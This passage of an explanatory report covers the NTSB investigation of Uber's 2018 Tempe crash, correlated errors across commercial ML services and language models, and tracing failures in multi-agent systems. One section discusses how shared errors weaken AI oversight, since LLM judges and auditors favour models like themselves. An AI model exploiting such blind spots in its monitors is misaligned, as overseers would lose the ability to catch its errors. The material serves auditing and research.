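Removing the delay alone would have made a modest difference. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking then within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber let braking build up at no more than 5 m/s³, and at that rate a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With no delay and the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

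The same limits allowed the car to stop from 44 mph in about 42 metres, a distance it covered in a little over two seconds at that speed. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 metres away and could still have stopped, but the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the left lane. The prediction component gave its warning too late for the car to stop under the braking rules. Testing either component alone could easily have missed this.

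The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

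Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, at the system's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model of car and speed, using a crash dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which makes Volvo's result more convincing.

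Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks and had no braking delay. It also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which changes would have saved her.

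### Findings from one record and from several

The NTSB could establish from the system's log alone when the sensors detected Herzberg, how the system's label for her changed and when the braking delay began. For other findings, it needed several records, and one record on its own would have been misleading.

That record was the video of the road, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found the lighting considerably better than it appears in the video. A police officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so this isn't a fair test of what a driver would normally notice. But the logged positions of Herzberg and the car show that nothing blocked the operator's view in the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

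The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. To stop in time, she would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight section of road. The 1.9-second limit seems cautious, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact. A braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one at constant speed, and allowing for this gives her about 2.7 seconds.

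To find out what the operator was doing, the NTSB needed at least three records. The video showed that she spent 34% of her time in motion looking down towards the centre console, but not what she was looking at. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. But an earlier part of the video showed her putting a phone in the console, and the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which included the time of the crash, 9:58.

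Comparing the video with the system's log also shows how badly the handover was designed. The software began waiting for the operator to take over 1.2 seconds before impact, but she didn't look up until about 1 second before impact, and the alert didn't sound until 0.2 seconds before. This finding depends on matching the clocks, because if the video's clock were a second off, it could look as if the alert had made her look up.

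Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's movements in Uber's log but could not confirm what Uber's sensors had detected. Volvo's pedestrian detection would have been the obvious second source, but it recorded nothing because it was switched off. The history of the labels therefore depends on data from Uber.

### When a better component makes the whole system worse

Uber changed several components at once, but engineers often repair one at a time. Two experiments on other systems show why repairing a single component can help less than expected.

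In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied software that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chooses the best one. The researchers paid people to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had people rate the captions.

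On 1,000 images, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector alone raised this to 68.0%, the language model alone to 59.3%, and the reranker alone to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, so without the experiment they might have worked on the wrong component first. Testing the full set of corrections cost $1,850.

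When people corrected only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly to 57.1%, a difference of seven captions that could be due to chance. In one more informative example, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people removed "computer" from the list, the caption got worse because the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead.

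In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call it a "self-defeating improvement" when one component does better on its own test but a later component that uses its output does worse, even after engineers retrain the later component on the new output.

A made-up example shows why retraining may not help. Suppose a car has two detectors and brakes only when both report a person. Engineers test them on 100 scenes, 50 of which contain a person:

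- Detector A reports all 50 people but also mistakes 10 shadows for people, so it is right in 90 scenes.
- Detector B reports all 50 people but also mistakes 20 road signs for people, so it is right in 80 scenes.

Detectors A and B never make the same mistake, so the car as a whole is right in all 100 scenes. The engineers then replace B with a detector that isn't fooled by road signs but is fooled by the same 10 shadows as A. The new B is right in 90 scenes, more than the old B, but the car now brakes for the 10 shadows and is also right in only 90. Retraining the braking component can't fix this, because both detectors give it the same answers for these shadows as for a person.

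Wu and colleagues divide the final component's avoidable error into three parts. The first arises when the earlier components' output lacks information the final component needs, as in this example. The second arises when the final component is too simple to use the information, and the third when it has too little training data to learn how. Improving an earlier component can increase any of the three.

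The effect also appeared in a more realistic system, which detects cars and pedestrians using two cameras. The system estimates distance from disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means a distance of 10 metres, and a disparity of 8 pixels means 50 metres. If the disparity estimate is one pixel too low, the system places the nearer object about a quarter of a metre too far away and the farther one about 7 metres too far away.

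The researchers replaced a model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. Average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for one car detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 for the other.

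Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, so drops of about one point could be due to chance. One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6, which is less likely to be chance. That drop is also more surprising, because they tested the detector only on people within 20 metres. They say noisier data on distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what pedestrians look like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, it scored 34.2 with the new distance model and 30.5 with the old one. But 34.2 is only about what it had scored with the old model and all the training data.

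Perfect distance estimates would have raised the first car detector's score to 68.1. Better estimates can therefore help a great deal, but only if they are more accurate for the objects the next component needs to find.

Uber's design carried a similar risk. If engineers had made the software quicker to correct its labels, the labels would have been right more often, but each correction would also have erased an object's history, so the path predictions could have become less accurate. The NTSB didn't test this, but the rule on label changes makes it plausible. Keeping the history, as Uber did after the crash, removes the problem.

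### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB's probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators.
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture.
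- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Visual Expert, a commentator's website, objects that this list leaves out the driving system itself. The objection is fair, because someone who read only the list would not learn that the software kept discarding Herzberg's positions. The NTSB does, however, criticise the software's limitations and the braking design in its detailed findings.

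The NTSB's findings on oversight may be the most useful for other companies. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed the person most likely to notice the operator looking at a phone.

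Prosecutors did not charge Uber (Streetsblog California, 2019), but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The two outcomes are compatible because identifying the causes of a crash is separate from assigning liability. Under federal regulations, the NTSB does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, so it could name an operator, a company, a pedestrian and a state agency in the same finding. The criminal court had to decide only what one defendant had done and how to punish her.

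### What investigators could obtain in 2025 and 2026

The NTSB relied heavily on Uber's cooperation in the Tempe investigation. The NTSB group that examined the driving system consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The NTSB therefore had expert help in reading the log, but a company under investigation prepared much of the evidence.

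The NTSB can subpoena a company's records, but its investigators may still need the company's engineers to explain the log.

Many cars also have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking around a crash. The long-standing US standard requires five seconds of pre-crash data, and in December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) extended this to 20 seconds for later models. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown a car travelling at about 44 mph and slowing only slightly before impact, but not that the software had labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle.

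Companies must also report serious crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA under an order the agency issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025. These reports describe the basic circumstances of each crash but don't include the full log of sensor data and predictions. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential.

A victim's family has less access than the NTSB. Federal law bars them from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages, so they have to obtain the underlying records through the court and pay their own experts to interpret them. A driver who owns the car may at least control the data in its event data recorder, but in a robotaxi crash the owner is often the company that the family is suing.

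Newer driving systems can be harder to investigate, even when the company cooperates. Uber's system had separate steps for labelling objects, predicting their paths and braking, and people could read the output of each step. Nushi and colleagues' method also requires readable output from each step. Some newer systems use one large neural network to turn camera images into driving decisions, so there may be no label such as "bicycle" to log. If the company has kept the camera footage and the exact version of the network, investigators can replay the crash and test how changes to the images affect the car's response, but they may not be able to reconstruct a table like the one for Tempe.

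## People whom every available model fails

The Tempe investigators had to explain how the parts of one system failed together. Separate systems can also fail together, even if they never exchange data. If a bank's speech recognition can't understand a customer, the customer can switch banks, but switching won't help if every bank's software makes the same mistake.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases among nine commercial AI services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. Three judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognised emotions in photographs of faces, and three recognised spoken commands. The researchers compared the services' answers on eleven of the standard datasets in HAPI, an earlier audit that had recorded the answers each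 year from 2020 to 2022.

Ecosystem-level analysis covers all the results one person gets from all the models they might deal with, whereas most evaluations measure one model at a time.

### The failure matrix

The analysis starts with a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each model. A cell contains 1 if the model got that person wrong and 0 if it got them right. The average of a column is that model's error rate. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure, meaning every available model got that person or input wrong.

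Toups and colleagues give the example of three companies hiring from ten great candidates. If all three wrongly reject the same two people, each company has an error rate of 20% and two people get no job offer. If each company instead rejects two different people, the error rates are still 20%, but everyone gets at least two offers. The difference shows only when each candidate's results are compared across all three companies.

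To find the people whom every model fails, an auditor needs results for the same people from every company. The companies usually can't see each other's decisions, so they may all be unaware of a systemic failure, and none has much reason to fix it alone. Toups and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers have someone monitor results across companies.

The rows in their own data are reviews, photographs and recordings, not people. A service that misreads one review hasn't shut anyone out, so the figures measure how often services fail on the same inputs and only indirectly indicate how many people have no service that works for them.

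### What independent errors would predict

Some overlap in the models' failures would happen by chance. As a baseline, Toups and colleagues assume that the models' errors are independent, so the chance that every model fails is the product of their error rates. They calculate the chance of every other number of failures from the same assumption.

One of the datasets, WAIMAI, has 12,000 Chinese reviews of food deliveries, each labelled positive or negative. The three services have error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%, so the baseline predicts that all three will be wrong on

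0.110 × 0.151 × 0.181 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3% of the reviews, which is about 36. The observed figure is 6.5%, or about 780. On all eleven datasets, the services were all wrong more often than the baseline predicts, and also all right more often.

Because there are only two possible labels, the three services always agree when all of them are wrong. An auditor who looked only for disagreements would therefore miss those 780 reviews. They make up 59% of the most accurate service's errors (6.5 ÷ 11.0), so comparing it with the other two would reveal at most 41% of its mistakes.

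The table extends this calculation to the four datasets with two labels. The first and third columns of figures come from Toups and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from their table of error rates.

| Dataset | Best service's error rate (%) | All three wrong, predicted (%) | All three wrong, observed (%) | Share of best service's errors that a discrepancy search misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
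| SHOP | 7.8 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 50 |
| YELP | 4.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 49 |
| IMDB | 13.6 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 32 |
| WAIMAI | 11.0 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 59 |

An audit wouldn't necessarily go better on IMDB, despite its lower figure, because the least accurate service was wrong on about 48% of the reviews and so disagreed with the other two on many that they had right. That service did equally badly on YELP, where an auditor would have had to check disagreements on at least 46% of the reviews to find half of the best service's mistakes.

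An auditor can also use these error rates to estimate how far to trust a unanimous answer. On WAIMAI, the three services' unanimous answers were wrong 7% to 9% of the time, compared with about 0.5% if their errors were independent. The services made 44.2 errors per 100 reviews. All three were wrong on 6.5 of those reviews, which accounts for 19.5 of the errors. The other 24.7 errors fall on reviews where one or two services failed, so the services disagreed on between 12 and 25 reviews in 100 and were unanimous on the remaining 75 to 88.

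On datasets with more than two labels, a systemic failure can still produce a discrepancy. If a photograph shows a frightened face and the three services return "sad", "angry" and "surprised", the auditor detects a conflict, although all three labels are wrong.

### What happened when the services improved

Toups and colleagues found that when a service improved, it did comparatively little for people whom every service had failed. They examined every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. Of the inputs the service got wrong in the first year, 27% were also misclassified by both of the other services, but only about 10% of its corrections were on such inputs.

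On WAIMAI, Amazon's error rate fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. Reviews that both competitors got wrong made up 36.7% of its earlier mistakes but only 11.6% of its corrections. Reviews that both competitors got right made up 64.7% of the corrections. Amazon's service corrected 78 systemic failures, which are reviews that all three services got wrong, but it also created 78 new ones by misclassifying reviews that it alone had previously got right.

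The paper's introduction states that none of Amazon's 303 improvements were on reviews that the other services got wrong. The 303 must be a net figure, because if 78 corrections are 11.6% of the total, Amazon's service corrected about 670 reviews and got wrong about 370 that it had previously got right.

A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence that anyone without a working service now has one. The companies didn't necessarily neglect the people who were worst off, since a review that two other services already read correctly is probably one of the easier ones to fix. When services got worse, the new mistakes also fell disproportionately on inputs that the others were already getting wrong.

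### Comparing the models with doctors

Toups and colleagues applied the same analysis to skin cancer. Two published models and two board-certified dermatologists had classified 656 photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and biopsies provided the ground truth. Both models misclassified the same photograph more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The two dermatologists did too, and the effect was larger for them, so a second opinion from another doctor isn't independent either.

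For the darkest skin, both models were wrong on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline. For the lightest skin, this happened 1.5 points less often than the baseline. The doctors' rate of shared failure did not vary significantly with skin tone. Earlier research had found that both models and doctors are less accurate on dark skin. Toups and colleagues present the models' tendency to fail together as an additional disparity.

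This result needs repeating on more data. If the three skin-tone groups were about equal in size, 8.2 points would be about 18 photographs. Toups and colleagues also left out a third model because it called almost every lesion benign, although including it made the disparity larger.

### Whether some inputs are simply harder

Models might fail together because some inputs are hard for any model. Most people would expect all three speech services to fail on a mumbled recording, even if their developers had nothing in common.

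Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out of their baseline. They argue that it depends on who is looking, since an image can be easy for people and hard for models, or hard only for models that learned from similar data. Adjusting for difficulty could therefore remove the very thing they wanted to measure. They also tested how much it might explain:

- Ten people had labelled each face in one of the emotion datasets. The services failed together more often on faces that the people disagreed about, but they also did so more than the baseline predicts on faces that all ten people labelled the same way.
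- On the 356 skin photographs that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together about as often as the baseline predicts. On the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong, they failed together much more often. They were also both right more often than predicted, which the researchers could not explain.
- They fitted a baseline with two kinds of input, easy and hard. To match the observed results, about a quarter of the inputs typically had to have error rates around 3.5 times the average.

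Difficulty therefore explains part of the pattern, and perhaps most of it on the skin photographs. The third test is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the amount of difficulty that best fitted the results they were trying to explain.

The WAIMAI figures suggest that difficulty can't explain all the errors the three services share. Suppose that on hard reviews, each service guesses at random, independently of the others. The best service was wrong on 11.0% of reviews, and the other two would each be wrong on at most half of those, so all three would be wrong on at most 11.0% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75% of reviews. In fact, all three were wrong on 6.5%, more than twice that. On some reviews, the services must have been more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because the customers were being sarcastic.

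The label could also be wrong. A customer might have written a friendly review but clicked the lowest rating. The failure matrix would count this as a systemic failure even if every service classified the review correctly, so an auditor should have someone read a sample of these reviews before blaming the services.

Toups and colleagues also reply that the cause makes no difference to the harm, since a person rejected by every employer is still unemployed. This is true, but the remedy depends heavily on the cause. A clearer recording may help with a mumbled command, while a shared gap in the training data calls for a model trained on different data.

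### Measuring shared errors in language models

Toups and colleagues knew little about how the companies had built their services, so they couldn't test whether shared training data or components caused the failures. Language models are easier to study because researchers can get many models' answers to the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard of four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, while models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

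This measure only partly avoids the objection about difficulty. A hard question can make two models wrong without leading them to the same wrong answer. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and even models with nothing in common could give the same plausible wrong answer.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

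Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from "error consistency", which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1, for an expected agreement of 0.82. If they are actually both right on 86 and both wrong on 6, the observed agreement is 0.92, and the error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

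This doesn't account for whether the models gave the same wrong answer in the six shared failures. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. With four options per question, CAPA is 0.57 if the models gave the same wrong answer all six times and 0.25 if they never did. It can also use the probability that each model assigns to every option. With only two options and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency, because each question has only one wrong answer.

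Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains much of the trend. Their study and the one by Kim and colleagues both used multiple-choice questions for these comparisons, and neither covers models released after early 2025.

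### How many opinions a panel is worth

Developers often ask several language models the same question and take the majority answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as ground truth.

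Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the average correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For k models with an average correlation of φ, the formula is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

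All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. According to the published figures, the models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them. A discrepancy search would miss the other 29, where they all gave the same wrong answer. On the remaining 22 of the 51, at least two wrong answers differed, which would have alerted an auditor.

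Adding models makes it rarer for every model to fail, but it doesn't necessarily help an auditor find the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct answer was often outvoted.

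Models also share errors on more obscure subjects. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems and gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. By Kohli's formula, 30 such estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. That study lists similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, but the correlation alone can't distinguish between them.

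People may give more independent opinions than models, at least on some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three datasets where the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was whatever most of the same annotators had said. People with similar training can also share errors, as the two dermatologists did when they failed together more than the models.

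### Why the baseline changes the answer

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raised a stronger form of the objection about difficulty. "Monoculture" means that many decisions depend on the same or very similar models. The paper reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used; Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. Its baseline predicts the chance of a correct answer from each model's ability and each question's difficulty. When difficulty was included, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

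However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If someone tests five copies of one model, all five get each question right or all five get it wrong. The calculation then labels every question very easy or very hard and finds no correlation left to explain, so the identical copies look independent.

Jo and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained 40 random forests, a type of model, to predict people's incomes. When they analysed only the random forests, these models appeared almost unrelated to one another. The similarity between them became visible when the researchers added other types of model, for which different people were hard to predict.

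The researchers conclude that the Helm data can't show whether its models share errors beyond what difficulty explains, because those models may be too alike. The Hugging Face models clustered more by who made them than by what they were good at, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so an auditor has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as normal.

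*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. It estimates how tempting each wrong answer is from how often the other models choose it, and uses that estimate as the baseline for each pair of models. This is fairer than assuming that models choose wrong answers at random, but a misconception shared by all the models becomes part of the baseline and doesn't show up as unusual.

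Measuring difficulty with people's answers avoids this circularity. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much the 100 annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction for independent models, or 14% with finer groups. People and models don't find the same things hard, so these figures probably understate the effect of difficulty, but they make it unlikely that difficulty explains nearly all of the gap.

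### Choosing a second model to check the first

Using a model from another company as the auditor may not avoid shared errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to check.

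In the fact-checking study, the gain from replacing the original judge depended on how much the replacement's errors actually overlapped with the judge's. The arrangement of models with the least overlap, an error consistency of 0.34, gained 10.0 points, while the one with the most, at 0.65, gained 3.0 points. The study compared only six arrangements and two judges, but the finding is easy to apply. An auditor can test several candidate models on a few hundred questions with known answers and pick one that is accurate and makes different mistakes.

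Shared errors can also distort the scores a language model gives other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It also underrates more accurate models when they correctly answer questions it gets wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

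### Job applicants whom every firm rejects

Kim and colleagues also used language models to simulate the hiring problem. Twenty models rated real résumés against real job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used a varied selection of the models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If every firm used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%.

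Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't a rate of wrongful exclusion. Kim and colleagues had people rate some of the résumés, but the exclusion figure doesn't use those ratings. A count of systemic failures, as Toups and colleagues define them, would include only the suitable applicants whom every firm rejected.

Using the same model has different effects when firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, and those who got jobs were happier with their employers when every firm used the same model. The same people received most of the offers and chose among them, and then the firms hired others. Using one model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Those who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, compared with seven times as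 likely when firms chose at random. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) even doubts that using a single algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. Kim and colleagues' second simulation gives this view some support, because 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs and 30 of them go without one whichever models the firms use. But the simulation covers only one round of hiring. If the firms keep using similar models, the same people may miss out again, and an auditor could detect this only by following individual applicants across rounds.

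## Finding the step at which a team of language-model agents failed

An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching the web, running code or editing files. Developers often split a long task among several agents with different roles, such as planning, doing the work and checking the results. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a single agent struggles with such tasks because the instructions for its different jobs start to conflict. But when agents depend on each other's work, a small mistake such as an invented fact can pass from one to the next, making it hard to find where the mistake began.

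Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure from the trace, the time-ordered record of what each agent received, produced and did. Most research assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, so the steps in every trace can be numbered in order. That assumption would be hard to apply to the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### The decisive error

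Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive error in a failed run is at step

t* = min { t : Z(run with step t corrected) = 0 }

In a made-up example, a company asks three agents what it will cost to send 12 people to a conference. This year's fee is €300 per person, and last year's was €250.

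| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for this year's fee |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens last year's page and reports €250 |
| 3 | Planner | Asks the checker to confirm the fee and the year |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms both without opening the page |
| 5 | Planner | Asks the researcher about group discounts |
| 6 | Researcher | Correctly reports 10% off for ten or more people |
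| 7 | Planner | Asks the checker for the total |
| 8 | Checker | Calculates 12 × €250 × 0.9 = €2,700 |
| 9 | Planner | Gives €2,700 as the answer |

The right answer is €3,240. The failure becomes visible at step 9, but the researcher opened the wrong page at step 2. The task would have succeeded if the researcher had opened the right page then, or if the checker had looked at the page at step 4 and sent the researcher back. Under the definition, the decisive error is the earlier of the two, which is the researcher's.

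The definition depends on what counts as a correction. Replacing €2,700 with €3,240 at step 8 would also give the right answer, but the checker's arithmetic was correct for the numbers it had. A sensible rule is to correct a step only if the agent could have done better with the information it had. That excludes step 8, which only passes on the earlier error.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark containing 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from systems that a program assembled. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an "orchestrator" directs a fixed team of agents. The tasks are questions that require web research and several steps of reasoning.

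Three experts first labelled the logs separately, then discussed the uncertain cases, and finally checked each other's work. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The guidelines required them to blame a single agent even if several had made mistakes. The experts didn't correct the steps and run the systems again, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened if they had.

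The researchers then asked language models to find the decisive error in three ways:

- **All-at-Once** gives the model the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
- **Step-by-Step** reveals the log one step at a time and stops when the model says it has reached the error.
- **Binary Search** asks which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

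Step-by-Step may pass over step 2 of the conference trace because nothing up to that point shows that €250 is wrong. Binary Search can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 64 steps takes six choices, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time. All-at-Once avoids both problems, but the model has to keep track of a long log.

The methods also differ in how much the model has to read. For a log of 50 steps, it reads 50 steps with All-at-Once, about 100 with Binary Search, and up to 1,275 with Step-by-Step. The last figure is high because the model rereads all the earlier steps each time it judges a new one.

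The best method correctly identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that step accuracy on Who&When falls from around 15% for logs of 10 steps to almost zero for logs approaching 100.

### What complete traces add

One reason for these low scores is that Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. In the conference trace, such a log would show that the checker confirmed the fee, but not whether the system had given it a link to the page or only the number 250. The checker is at fault if it ignored a link, but if it received only the number, the developer should change how the system passes messages.

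Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers can't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, or about 39 of them. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, published in April 2026, has 220 failed traces that include three things the earlier logs left out:

- The full input to each agent at each step, including its instructions and the earlier messages it could see.
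- Metadata about the whole system, such as the list of agents, their tools and the program code.
- A copy of the system that an investigator can run again from any step.

The researchers collected the traces with a small program that sat between the agents and the language model and copied every request and reply. This required no changes to the agents. CSIRO's catalogue pairs this kind of recorder with an auditor. Unusually, the records here already share a format and a numbering.

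Of the 220 traces, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 91 from Magentic-One. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, which fixes software bugs. It is a single agent, so the benchmark treats its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components.

To measure the value of complete traces, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record and tested the same tool on what was left. The tool was a language model that could open any step and also had the correct answer to the task or the result of the software tests.

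| What the tool could read | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66 | 30 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Outputs and metadata | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the first and last rows as an improvement of 22% for agents and 76% for steps, and conclude that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information. But the gains in percentage points are almost the same, 12 for agents and 13 for steps. The relative gain for steps is much larger only because steps start from 17% and agents from 54%.

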